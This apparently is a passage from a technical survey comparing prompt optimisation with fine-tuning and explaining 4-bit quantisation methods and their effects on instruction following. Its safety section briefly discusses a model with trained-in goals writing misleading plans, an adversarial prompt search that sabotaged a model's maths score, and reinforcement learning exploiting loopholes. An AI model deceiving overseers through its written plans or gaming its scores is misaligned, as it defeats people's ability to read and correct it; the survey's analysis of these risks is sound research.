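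4. The software picks a prompt from the pool to improve next, and repeats the process until it reaches a limit on the number of runs.

In the last step, the software chooses among prompts that each score best on at least one task, even if other prompts have higher averages. Always improving the prompt with the best average tended to yield one good idea and then no further progress.

The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO used 24,000 runs of the program for each benchmark, and GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100. The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B, an open fine-tuned model.

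| Benchmark | Before | Weight training | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following constraints) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
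| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

Most of GEPA's advantage came from the first two benchmarks, where a good prompt can explain how to search. For one call, the original prompt was little more than an instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary. The optimised prompt explained that the first search usually covers only one part of the question and the next query should look for what is missing.

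GEPA gained less than two points on IFBench, which measures instruction following most directly. Weight training did slightly worse than no training, but Pyatkin's group used it to raise another model's score on the same test by 19 points, with far more than 24,000 runs. GEPA shows that prompts can do better than a fairly small amount of weight training, which is useful to someone with a small budget.

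Optimised prompts can also transfer between models. Prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9 points, compared with 12 points for prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 mini itself. A program that uses such prompts may therefore be less tied to one supplier than Millidge expected.

### Results since GEPA

In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, including GEPA's lead author, alternated between optimising prompts with GEPA and training the weights with reinforcement learning. They concluded that prompt optimisation alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights. On a harder version of HoVer, the new prompts with the original weights solved 10.6% of problems, the new weights with the original prompt solved 11.6%, and the new prompts and weights together solved 21.2%. Combining the methods also matched the best score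 from reinforcement learning alone in 1.4 to 3 times fewer training steps, depending on the task.

Other experiments from 2026 show how much depends on the task:

- *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) used GEPA to raise a DeepSeek model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt told the model to output only the final answer, so some of the gain probably came from better formatting.
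- In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), GEPA made Qwen3-8B better at noughts and crosses but left a large gap in skill, which the researchers thought only weight training could close. The model also became more predictable. Against one opponent, the number of different games in 200 fell from 96 to 6.
- *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to try to make Qwen3-8B approve of users' actions in the same cases as people did. After about 8,000 scored replies, it had found no prompt better than the original.

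*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) explains the difference by saying that a prompt can only search among behaviours the model is already capable of, while fine-tuning changes which behaviours are possible. That fits the results on noughts and crosses, but a failed search doesn't prove that no good prompt exists. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that comparisons depend on how well each method searches and what feedback it gets. For example, GEPA uses error messages, while reinforcement learning usually gets a single number for each run. It is therefore hard to tell how much of GEPA's advantage comes from changing prompts and how much from the richer feedback.

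### A small model trained for a voice agent

Fine-tuning beat prompting most clearly on the style of replies. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) tried to make a voice assistant sound natural. They counted a reply as conversational if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, which rates text by the length of its words and sentences.

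With a detailed prompt that mentioned this target, the small open model Llama 3.2 1B gave conversational replies 23.1% of the time, and the hosted model GPT-4.1 mini did so 45.6% of the time. After fine-tuning on 9,000 question-and-answer pairs, the Llama model reached 97.4%, even with a simpler prompt. With the best settings, 100 pairs were enough to reach about 95%, but other settings left the model at 23%.

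The study favours fine-tuning in some ways. Marquardt and Brule kept only training answers that scored at least 75 on the same scale, and they compared the resulting model with one hand-written prompt instead of an optimised one. Restack, which sponsored the study, sells software for deploying custom models. The training data came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a hosted model that Google had already fine-tuned, so the small model's builders still relied on a large developer.

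A program might have closed much of the gap without fine-tuning. Code can compute the reading-ease score instantly, so the program could reject a hard-to-read reply and ask again. If GPT-4.1 mini's failures were independent, allowing up to five tries would raise its success rate from 45.6% to 95%. But a person waiting for a spoken answer would notice the delay, whereas a fine-tuned model gets the style right on the first try.

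### Starting from fine-tuned models

Almost all these experiments started from fine-tuned models. Soylu's group used the chat or instruct versions of Mistral and Llama, and the Llama that Marquardt and Brule call "base" is also the instruct version. The experiments show what a program can add to a model developer's fine-tuning, but not whether a program can replace it.

Tiwari's mathematics experiment comes closer. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3 8B only on worked mathematics solutions. Reinforcement learning then raised its score from 20.0% to 47.2%, but optimised prompts added almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the model was too poor at following instructions to benefit from the prompts. Agrawal's group likewise credits GEPA's success mainly to how well recent models follow instructions and reflect on their own output.

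Grammars, retries and votes depend less on the model following instructions. The Olmo 3 7B base model, with a few megabytes of added information, met 68.5% of IFEval's constraints. If code could check each constraint perfectly and failures were independent, up to seven tries per step would be enough for a 100-step program to succeed about 95% of the time. Nobody has run this test, and the success rate would be lower if failures clustered on particular prompts. The check also wouldn't measure the quality of the replies.

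The fourth premise is therefore false for steps whose output can be checked accurately with little compute, and for steps with short answers that a program can compare and choose between by vote. It is much more plausible for open-ended steps such as writing and planning, because the program has to rely on another model's judgement, and the best-supported way to improve a weak model is still some amount of fine-tuning.

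### Agency in the program or in the weights

There is also a safety argument about how much of a system's ability should come from its program. It concerns agency, the capacity to pursue a goal through a series of actions. A base model only predicts text, so the agency of a system built on it must come from somewhere else. The model might imitate people in its training text, fine-tuning might select for models that achieve goals, or the program might supply a goal and prompt the model for plans.

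The argument holds that agency is by far the safest when the program supplies it. The goal is in a prompt and the plans pass between calls as ordinary text, so people can read and change both. Training that rewards a model for achieving results in the world may give it goals that nobody chose and that are hard to see. On this view, developers should fine-tune models to give honest and helpful answers to single requests, and leave the pursuit of larger goals to the program.

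Meyerson and colleagues make a related case for splitting tasks. A call given only one small step has little influence, is easy to audit, and can often use a smaller model with fewer dangerous abilities. However, a model given only one step can't detect whether the whole program is harmful, so it has less chance to refuse.

The main objection is that written steps may not show what the model computes. A reader can see a plan passed between two calls but not the calculation that produced it. Laubrock's probes found information inside models that was missing from their answers, so a model's text can omit some of what it has represented. If training has given the model goals of its own, it might have a reason to write misleading plans.

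A prompt can also be easy to read and still have an effect that readers wouldn't predict. Agrawal's group ran GEPA in reverse to find instructions that would make GPT-5 mini fail at competition mathematics without changing the task. The resulting prompt added harmless facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. The model's score fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it ended its replies with the placeholder for the answer instead of the answer.

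Optimising the program automatically carries some of the risks of training, because software that searches thousands of prompts for the highest score can also select for unwanted behaviour. Training the weights may still be worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* discusses research by Liu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes than methods that left the weights unchanged. In one example, about social media engagement, the gap was 25-fold, though the paper warns against treating this as a general figure.

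Developers train models to act as agents, so this behaviour is part of the weights. *RLPE* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a widely used way to improve how models use tools as agents, and DeepSeek credits its recent gains largely to tasks and simulated environments in which its models practise such work. People who download one of these models get this behaviour too, even if their program needs only a model that answers one request at a time.

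## How 4-bit quantisation works

To run a downloaded model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep the weights in memory. Developers have usually released weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and the memory needed for the weights is:

bytes = parameters × bits per weight / 8

An 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and 4.5 GB at 4.5 bits. A 70-billion-parameter model shrinks from 140 GB to about 39 GB. The largest models can be too big for one machine unless they are quantised. *Calibration and Transformation-Free Weight-Only LLMs Quantization via Dynamic Grouping* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Its weights take 1.34 TB at 16 bits and 671 GB at 8 bits, while a server with eight NVIDIA H100 processors has 640 GB of memory. At 4.5 bits, the weights would take about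 377 GB. These figures leave out the memory a model needs for the text it is working on.

### Rounding a block of weights

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. The simplest method divides the weights into blocks and gives each block a scale s. It then stores each weight w as a whole number q between −8 and 7:

q = round(w / s), and the restored weight is s × q

A block might hold the four weights 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.04. In March 2023 llama.cpp set the scale to the largest absolute value in the block divided by 7, which here is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. The program's creator, ggerganov (2023), described this rule in *Investigate alternative approach for Q4 quantization* while looking for a better one.

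| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored number | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.7 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

No restored weight is off by more than half the scale, or 0.05, but that is enough to turn 0.04 into zero.

Real blocks are larger. Q4_0, the basic 4-bit format in llama.cpp, uses blocks of 32 weights that share one 16-bit scale. The scale adds 16 / 32 = 0.5 bits per weight, so a "4-bit" model in this format uses 4.5 bits per weight.

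If −0.70 were 7.0 instead, the scale would be 1.0, the other three weights would all round to 0, and the restored block would be 0, 7, 0, 0. If a whole matrix of millions of weights shared one scale, one outlier like this could make nearly all of them round to 0. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) explain in *QLoRA* that weights are quantised in blocks so that an outlier harms only the weights in its own block. Smaller blocks limit the damage further but need more scales. 16-bit scales add 0.125 bits per weight with blocks of 128 weights, and 1 bit per weight with blocks of 16.

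Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, gives a standard approximation for the size of the error. If the weights in a block lie between −a and a, and each gets b bits, the distance between neighbouring values is about:

Δ = 2a / (2^b − 1)

The average squared error is about Δ² / 12. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes Δ 17 times as large and the squared error about 290 times as large. Smaller blocks can sometimes halve a, which cuts the squared error to a quarter.

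### GPTQ: correcting later weights for earlier errors

Plain rounding keeps the error in each weight as small as possible. But a layer of the network multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds up the results, so the errors in different weights can accumulate or cancel. GPTQ, which Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) introduced in a paper of the same name, looks for the quantised weights that change the layer's output least. It minimises:

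‖WX − ŴX‖²

W is the layer's original weight matrix and Ŵ is the quantised matrix. X holds the layer's inputs when the model processes a small sample of text, called calibration data. The expression sums the squared differences between the two outputs.

GPTQ handles one layer at a time:

1. Run the calibration data through the model and record the layer's inputs.
2. Round the first column of weights to the nearest allowed values.
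3. Adjust the columns that are still unrounded, to cancel as much of the resulting output error as possible.
4. Round the next column, including its adjustment, and continue to the last one.

Suppose a layer has two weights, 0.33 and 0.14, both inputs are always 1, and the scale is 0.1. The correct output is 0.47. Plain rounding gives 0.3 and 0.1, so the output is 0.40. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3 and adds the missing 0.03 to the second, which becomes 0.17 and rounds to 0.2, so the output is 0.50. The second weight is further from its original value than under plain rounding, but the output error falls from 0.07 to 0.03.

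The general rule for the adjustment, after rounding the weight w_q, is:

δ = −(w_q − round(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq × (H⁻¹)_:,q, where H = 2XXᵀ

Here "round" means rounding to the nearest allowed value, and δ lists the changes to the remaining weights. The matrix H describes how the layer's inputs vary together. When two inputs usually rise and fall together, as in the example, changing one weight can make up for an error in the other. The formula gives no adjustment when the inputs are unrelated, because this compensation isn't possible.

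An earlier method used the same correction but chose a separate rounding order for each row of the matrix. It took about an hour to quantise an image network with 25 million parameters. Frantar and colleagues found that using one fixed order for all rows worked nearly as well. This let them update H⁻¹ once per column instead of once per weight, and they could quantise a 175-billion-parameter model in about four hours on one processor.

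*G²PTQ* (2026) describes GPTQ and its variants as still the de facto standard. It also notes that GPTQ assumes the model is fully trained, so it ignores information about which small weight changes would still reduce the model's overall error.

### AWQ: protecting the weights that matter most

AWQ is based on the observation that a few weights matter far more than the rest. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) rounded the weights of Meta's OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, which raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1% of the channels at 16 bits, where a channel is all the weights that multiply the same input. Perplexity fell to 11.39 when they chose the channels with the largest inputs, but choosing those with the largest weights hardly helped, at 22.37. The inputs matter because an error in a weight does more harm when the weight multiplies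 a large number.

Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one matrix is awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects the important weights in another way. It multiplies them by a factor s before rounding and divides the matching inputs by s:

(w × s) × (x / s) = w × x

This would change nothing without rounding, but the rounding error in the weight stays about the same size on average while the input it multiplies is now smaller. In the worked block, suppose 0.33 is the important weight and s is 2. The doubled weight, 0.66, is still smaller than 0.70, so the scale remains 0.1 and the weight rounds to 0.7. Since the input is halved, the weight acts as 0.35, which is off by 0.02 instead of 0.03.

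Too large a factor makes rounding coarser for the other weights in the block. With s = 4, for example, the important weight becomes 1.32, which raises the scale to about 0.19. On OPT-6.7B, a factor of 2 gave the best result of those the researchers tried. AWQ therefore searches for a compromise in each layer. It sets each channel's factor to the average size of its input, raised to a power α, tries values of α between 0 and 1, and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least.

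Lin, Tang and colleagues argue that GPTQ can fit its corrections too closely to the calibration data and do worse on other kinds of text. AWQ uses much less information from that data, mainly the average size of each input.

### NF4: spacing the values to match the weights

Q4_0 spaces its 16 values evenly, but most weights lie close to zero. Dettmers and colleagues designed NF4 (4-bit NormalFloat) to put more values there. They assumed that weights follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and chose the values so that each should represent about the same number of weights. The values near zero are −0.091, 0, 0.080 and 0.161, while those at the upper end are much further apart, at 0.563, 0.723 and 1.

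To quantise a block of 64 weights, the software divides each weight by the largest absolute value in the block and stores the position of the nearest NF4 value. In the worked block, the weight 0.04 becomes 0.04 / 0.70 = 0.057. The nearest NF4 value is 0.080, so the restored weight is 0.080 × 0.70 = 0.056 instead of 0. The errors in 0.12 and 0.33 also become smaller.

Dettmers and colleagues also quantised the scales. One 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 0.5 bits per weight. Storing each scale in 8 bits, with another 32-bit number for every 256 scales, reduces this to 0.127 bits per weight and saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model.

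Model weights follow a normal distribution only approximately. When Dettmers and colleagues tested the weights of each unit of LLaMA 7B separately, 7.5% of the units failed a test for normality, compared with the 5% expected by chance. But Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, found that the weights of Llama 3.1 8B taken together have many more extreme values than a normal distribution. Both can be true because combining normal distributions of different widths produces more extreme values than a single normal distribution has.

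### The llama.cpp formats: different precision for different layers

Q4_0 uses values on both sides of zero, which wastes some of them if most weights in a block have the same sign. Q4_1 also stores an offset m for each block and restores a weight as s × q + m, with q between 0 and 15. The offset adds half a bit per weight, for a total of 5 bits.

A later format, Q4_K, has an offset without the extra storage. *Explanation of the new k-quant methods* describes a "super-block" made of eight blocks of 32 weights. Each block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset, which are restored to their proper size using two 16-bit numbers shared across the super-block. The total is 256 × 4 + 8 × 12 + 2 × 16 = 1,152 bits for 256 weights, or 4.5 bits each.

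The files that people usually download also mix formats. In the presets Q4_K_S and Q4_K_M, most of the model's matrices use 4 bits and some use more. For Llama 2 7B, the documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* lists averages of 4.58 bits per weight with Q4_K_S and 4.84 with Q4_K_M. Kurt quantised Llama 3.1 8B with Q4_K_M and got a file 69.4% smaller than the 16-bit original. That is about 4.9 GB, roughly a tenth more than the formula gives at 4.5 bits.

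Contributors developed these formats through discussions and code changes on GitHub, so there is little formal description of them. Kurt notes that most advice on choosing one has been anecdotal. GPTQ and AWQ, by contrast, are methods for choosing the stored numbers and can work with more than one format.

### Quantising the arithmetic

Most uses of these methods quantise only the weights. The software converts each weight back to 16 bits just before using it, so the multiplication is ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Practitioners call this W4A16, for 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next). Quantising the weights can still make a model generate text faster, because moving weights out of memory usually takes longer than multiplying them.

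Quantising the activations as well (W4A4) lets a suitable processor multiply 4-bit numbers directly. Activations are harder to quantise accurately than weights, because some are up to 100 times larger than average. Software also has to quantise the activations for every token, but the weights only once.

Software can reduce outliers by mixing the numbers in a block before rounding them. For example, it can replace a block of two numbers, a and b, with (a + b) / √2 and (a − b) / √2. This turns 7.0 and 0.1 into about 5.0 and 4.9, so neither is an outlier. Mixing the weights in the same way leaves the layer's output unchanged, apart from rounding. The version for larger blocks is called a Hadamard rotation.

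### MXFP4 and NVFP4

Two newer formats store 4-bit floating-point numbers, and recent processors can calculate with them directly. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation supports both, and AMD has adopted one of them, MXFP4. In both formats, one bit gives the sign and the other three select a magnitude of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. As in NF4, the values are closer together near zero.

The formats differ in their blocks and scales:

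- MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 weights with an 8-bit scale, for 4.25 bits per weight. The scale must be a power of two, such as 0.125 or 0.25, which makes the hardware simpler.
- NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, uses blocks of 16 with an 8-bit scale that can take values between the powers of two, for 4.5 bits per weight. It also has one scale for the whole matrix.

In the worked block, the ideal scale maps the largest weight, 0.70, to 6, so it is 0.70 / 6, or about 0.117. NVFP4 can store almost exactly that value, but MXFP4 has to use 0.125. The table shows the restored weights in each format, leaving out NVFP4's scale for the whole matrix.

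| Format | 0.12 | −0.70 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced values | 0.100 | −0.700 | 0.300 | 0 |
| NF4 | 0.113 | −0.700 | 0.309 | 0.056 |
| MXFP4 | 0.125 | −0.750 | 0.375 | 0.063 |
| NVFP4 | 0.117 | −0.703 | 0.352 | 0.059 |

MXFP4's coarse scale makes even the largest weight inaccurate. Four weights are too few to show which format is best, but Egiazarian and colleagues found the same weakness in Llama 3.1 8B. When they quantised both its weights and its activations, the model lost more accuracy with MXFP4 than with NVFP4 under every method they tried.

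The best method also depends on the format. Egiazarian and colleagues found that Hadamard rotations improved MXFP4 but made NVFP4 worse when they used plain rounding. NVFP4's small blocks already prevent most of the damage from outliers, and its precise scale preserves the largest number in each block well. A rotation spreads that number's value over the whole block, so this benefit is lost.

### Training a model for low precision

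The methods above usually start from a finished model, and researchers call this post-training quantisation. (The "post-training" here has nothing to do with fine-tuning.) The alternative is quantisation-aware training, in which the model learns weights that still work after rounding. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes using it with MXFP4 from the start of supervised fine-tuning. In outline, each training step works as follows:

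1. Round the weights to MXFP4 and convert them back to 16 bits.
2. Calculate the model's output with the rounded weights.
3. Work out how each weight should change, as if there had been no rounding.
4. Apply the changes to an unrounded copy of the weights.

The third step is a deliberate inaccuracy called the straight-through estimator. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, moving a weight from 0.33 to 0.331 doesn't change the output, because both round to 0.3. An exact calculation would therefore leave the weight unchanged, and training would stop. With the estimator, small changes accumulate in the unrounded copy until the weight passes 0.35 and rounds to 0.4.

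Quantisation also reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning, most of which is spent generating practice replies. *InfiX-V1* uses 4-bit weights to generate these replies faster. Rounding the weights during training as well makes the generation and training parts of the system assign similar probabilities to the same text.

In this procedure, the calculations still use 16-bit numbers. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) uses 4-bit numbers in the matrix multiplications, both when the model computes its output and when the software calculates how to change the weights. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, helps make this possible. If the available values are 0.1 apart, 0.33 has a 70% chance of becoming 0.3 and a 30% chance of becoming 0.4, so the results average 0.33.

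### Models released in 4-bit form

In 2023 Lin, Tang and colleagues wrote that quantisation-aware training could not easily scale to large language models. Developers have since used it on some of the largest open models and released those models with most weights already in 4 bits.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | 4-bit format |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | about 20 and 120 billion | MXFP4 |
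| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | about 1 trillion | Integers |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Pro | DeepSeek | 284 billion and 1.6 trillion | Floating point |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | MXFP4 |

These are all mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and selects 16 at a time, according to its Hugging Face page. The developers quantised the experts to 4 bits and kept most other weights at higher precision. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, NVIDIA lists the experts at 4 bits and the other weights at 8. Quantising only the experts saves nearly as much memory as quantising everything, because the experts hold most of the weights.

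The 4-bit format is now part of fine-tuning for some of these models. NVIDIA reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 for MXFP4 from the supervised stage onward, with 8-bit activations. The table on Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* page shows that DeepSeek released its V4 base models at 8 bits and the fine-tuned versions with 4-bit experts. People who download these fine-tuned models therefore get the developer's own quantisation as well as its instruction training, and don't have to choose a quantisation method themselves.

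Training a model for 4-bit weights also changes what "full precision" means. The usual way to measure the damage from quantisation is to compare a 4-bit model with its 16-bit original. On Hugging Face, a user asked whether Moonshot would release a 16-bit Kimi K3, and others replied that the 4-bit version was the model. Moonshot may still have an unrounded copy from training, but it would not be an original in the usual sense, because its purpose was to produce good 4-bit weights.

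Comparisons for these models now often use a 4-bit version as the baseline. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4* page reports that an MXFP4 version of Kimi K2.6 scored 89.05% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, against 89.62% for Moonshot's own 4-bit release. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 GGUF* page compares smaller versions with a "lossless reference" of 1,453.9 GiB, which is about 4.5 bits per weight for 2.8 trillion parameters. A small reported loss for one of these models therefore doesn't show how it would compare with a version trained and run at 16 bits.

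Shrinking such a model further, or converting it to another format, means rounding weights that the developer has already rounded. The manual page for Debian's *llama-quantize* warns that this can severely reduce quality compared with starting from 16 or 32 bits. In the worked block, MXFP4 turns 0.04 into 0.0625. Quantising the result again with evenly spaced values gives a scale of 0.107, which rounds the weight up to 0.107, more than two and a half times the original. Software can avoid the second rounding by supporting the developer's own format, as llama.cpp does for gpt-oss.

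## What 4-bit quantisation does to instruction following

Quantising a fine-tuned model to 4 bits largely preserves its instruction following as measured by IFEval, at least for one widely used 8-billion-parameter model. Very small models can lose much more, and an agent can make many more mistakes at 4 bits even when its final score stays the same.

### IFEval and arithmetic by format

In January 2026 Kurt converted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to 13 llama.cpp formats and gave every version the same tests. The table shows some of the results. The IFEval column shows the average of that test's four scores, and GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems.

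| Format | IFEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 78.93 | 77.63 | 63.50 |
| Q3_K_S | 73.89 | 68.31 | 59.31 |
| Q3_K_L | 79.14 | 74.07 | 62.31 |
| Q4_0 | 77.46 | 75.66 | 62.20 |
| Q4_1 | 78.45 | 76.04 | 63.17 |
| Q4_K_S | 80.26 | 77.33 | 62.06 |
| Q4_K_M | 79.06 | 77.41 | 62.43 |
| Q5_0 | 80.14 | 79.08 | 63.18 |
| Q5_K_S | 79.50 | 75.66 | 63.36 |
| Q8_0 | 78.79 | 77.48 | 63.43 |

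At 4 and 5 bits, IFEval scores stayed between 77.5% and 80.3%. The test has only 541 prompts, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance, and the 4-bit versions that beat the original are probably no better than it.

At 4 bits and above, arithmetic scores depended more on the format than on the number of bits. The 5-bit formats scored between 75.66% and 79.08%, while Q4_K_M scored almost the same as the 8-bit version. Perplexity did not predict the difference, since Q5_0 and Q5_K_S both had a perplexity of 7.43. Only the smallest 3-bit format did clearly worse on all three tests.

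We can't tell from these scores whether a long program would still work. If each call's success rate fell from 99.9% to 99%, the change would be too small to detect given IFEval's sampling error, but most runs of a 100-call program would fail if nothing caught the errors.

### Invented software packages

In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) found far more damage. They asked five Qwen models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, for commands to install packages of ready-made code in the programming language Go, and counted the packages that did not exist. On prompts adapted from a set of programming exercises, the smallest model invented 53.58% of its packages at full precision and 98.78% at 4 bits.

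Larger models did not always lose less. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, the share of invented packages changed at 4 bits as follows:

| Parameters | Change in invented packages (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +55.5 |
| 1.5 billion | +16.8 |
| 3 billion | +58.8 |
| 7 billion | −23.8 |
| 14 billion | +6.6 |

The improvement in the 7-billion-parameter model is less impressive than it looks. The 4-bit version named only 1,655 packages, compared with 4,185 for the original, so it may have left out the harder cases. On the other two sets of prompts, it named more nonexistent packages than the 8-bit version did.

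This study differs from Kurt's in model size, quantisation method and task, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters most. The smallest Qwen model has a sixteenth as many parameters as Kurt's Llama. Haque's group used the bitsandbytes library, which quantises the main weight matrices the same way, whereas presets such as Q4_K_M give some of them more bits.

The method is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) used the same library on models of roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters, and accuracy on one-word answers usually fell by only 1 to 4%. Exceptions included a 14% drop for Llama 2 7B in detecting toxic comments.

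The effect of quantisation probably depends a lot on the task. A Go package's name is usually a web address, and one wrong word can leave it pointing to nothing, while a model can meet a word limit in many ways. Haque and colleagues counted a package as real if its address responded, which can misclassify some real packages. But they applied the same check to every version, so misclassification probably doesn't explain such a large increase. A program that needs exact names can look each one up before using it.

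### Larger models and fewer bits

*Beyond 4 Bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short-answer questions and on longer tasks in school mathematics and Python programming. With the best 4-bit method for each test, short-answer scores fell by only 1.3 to 2.3 points. On the longer tasks, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) lost 7.4 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.9. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, gained 4.4, which the researchers treat as no loss.

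Larger models often lose less to quantisation, but a builder with limited memory has to choose between a large model with few bits per weight and a smaller one with more. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) compared these options on general-knowledge questions altered in 15 ways and found that 4-bit models had the best accuracy for a given amount of memory. An 8-bit version stays closer to the original model, but the same memory can hold a 4-bit model with twice as many parameters. However, larger models' confidence was a worse guide to which of their answers were wrong, so a program shouldn't give it more weight than a smaller model's.

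At 2 bits, each weight has only four possible values. The ordinary rounding methods that Sukthanker and colleagues tried reduced short-answer scores to chance and scores on longer tasks to zero. Methods that choose patterns for several weights together did much better. For example, one method stores a 16-bit number for every eight weights, which selects one of 65,536 patterns from a table. This takes 2 bits per weight, plus the space for the table.

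The next table compares the original models with 2-bit versions made with one of these methods, before any repair training. The IFEval column shows the strict prompt-level score.

| Model | Version | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 16-bit | 69.7 | 81.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2-bit | 43.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16-bit | 82.6 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2-bit | 72.6 | 58.0 |

Both models kept more of their instruction-following ability than of their arithmetic ability. Brief further training that adjusted only the stored patterns raised the Qwen model's IFEval score to 74.7%.

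The Qwen model's advantage may not come from its mixture-of-experts design. It has about eight times as many parameters as Phi-4-mini, and OLMoE, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, kept only about 64% of its original score on the longer tasks. Sukthanker and colleagues do not settle the cause.

In long reasoning on difficult mathematics problems, a 2-bit version of the Qwen model got stuck repeating itself more often than the original, and accuracy fell from 72.1% to 40.5%. Penalising repeated tokens raised the 2-bit version's accuracy to 63.4% and the original's to 77.1%, which narrowed the gap from 31.6 percentage points to 13.7.

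### Long inputs and other languages

Most of these tests use short English prompts. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) tested whether models could find information in much longer inputs. Losses grew with input length, and 4-bit methods lowered accuracy by up to 23% on average at 128,000 tokens. In languages other than English, accuracy fell by up to five times as much. The losses varied considerably between models.

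The risk is greatest for agents that keep adding tool results to the same prompt, and smaller for programs with short prompts, like Schlag's.

A more recent study suggests that quantisation need not hurt performance on shorter tasks in other languages. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models on tool use in Polish, at precisions from 8 bits down to 2. One 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well from 8 bits down to 3. Giving it one chance to correct a malformed step helped more than extra precision, raising its success rate at 8 bits from 44.8% to 56.7%. The same chance did not help an 11-billion-parameter model at 8 or 3 bits.

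### Answers that change in both directions

Two versions of a model can have the same accuracy and still get different questions right. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that compression turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, changes they called flips. The numbers in each direction were similar, so accuracy hardly changed. On MT-Bench, where models write longer replies, the compressed versions were significantly worse.

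Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If quantisation makes 40 of those answers wrong and corrects 40 of the other 100, accuracy is still 90%, but 80 results have changed. The real share can be smaller. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) found that 4-bit quantisation changed 265 of 9,000 yes-or-no answers about images, while accuracy barely changed.

Flips happen mainly where the model was already undecided. Before choosing a token, the model gives each candidate a score. If the right token leads its closest competitor by a margin m, rounding the weights changes the margin to:

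m′ = m + η

Here η is the error that quantisation adds to the difference between the scores. With only two candidate tokens, a lead of 0.1 gives the right token a probability of about 52%, and an error of −0.2 puts the competitor ahead. With a lead of 3, the right token has a probability of about 95%, and the same error lowers it by only one percentage point.

*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes research by Proskurina and colleagues that supports this account. They found that 4-bit quantisation did the most harm on questions where the original model had low confidence.

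When a call returns a single token, the model can't correct a mistake in later tokens. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on exam questions, which it had to answer with one letter and no reasoning. The original scored 18.09%, and two 4-bit versions scored 15.99% and 14.92%. The original's low score suggests that many of its choices were close, so this is a severe test. But programs also use single-token calls, for instance to choose the next step.

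Flips are a particular problem for a program tuned to one version. In the example with 1,000 questions, the builder may have found the original model's 100 failures and added checks or in-context examples for them. The 4-bit version answers 40 of those 100 questions correctly without the fixes but fails on 40 others that the program wasn't written to handle, so the program gets worse even though the model's accuracy is unchanged.

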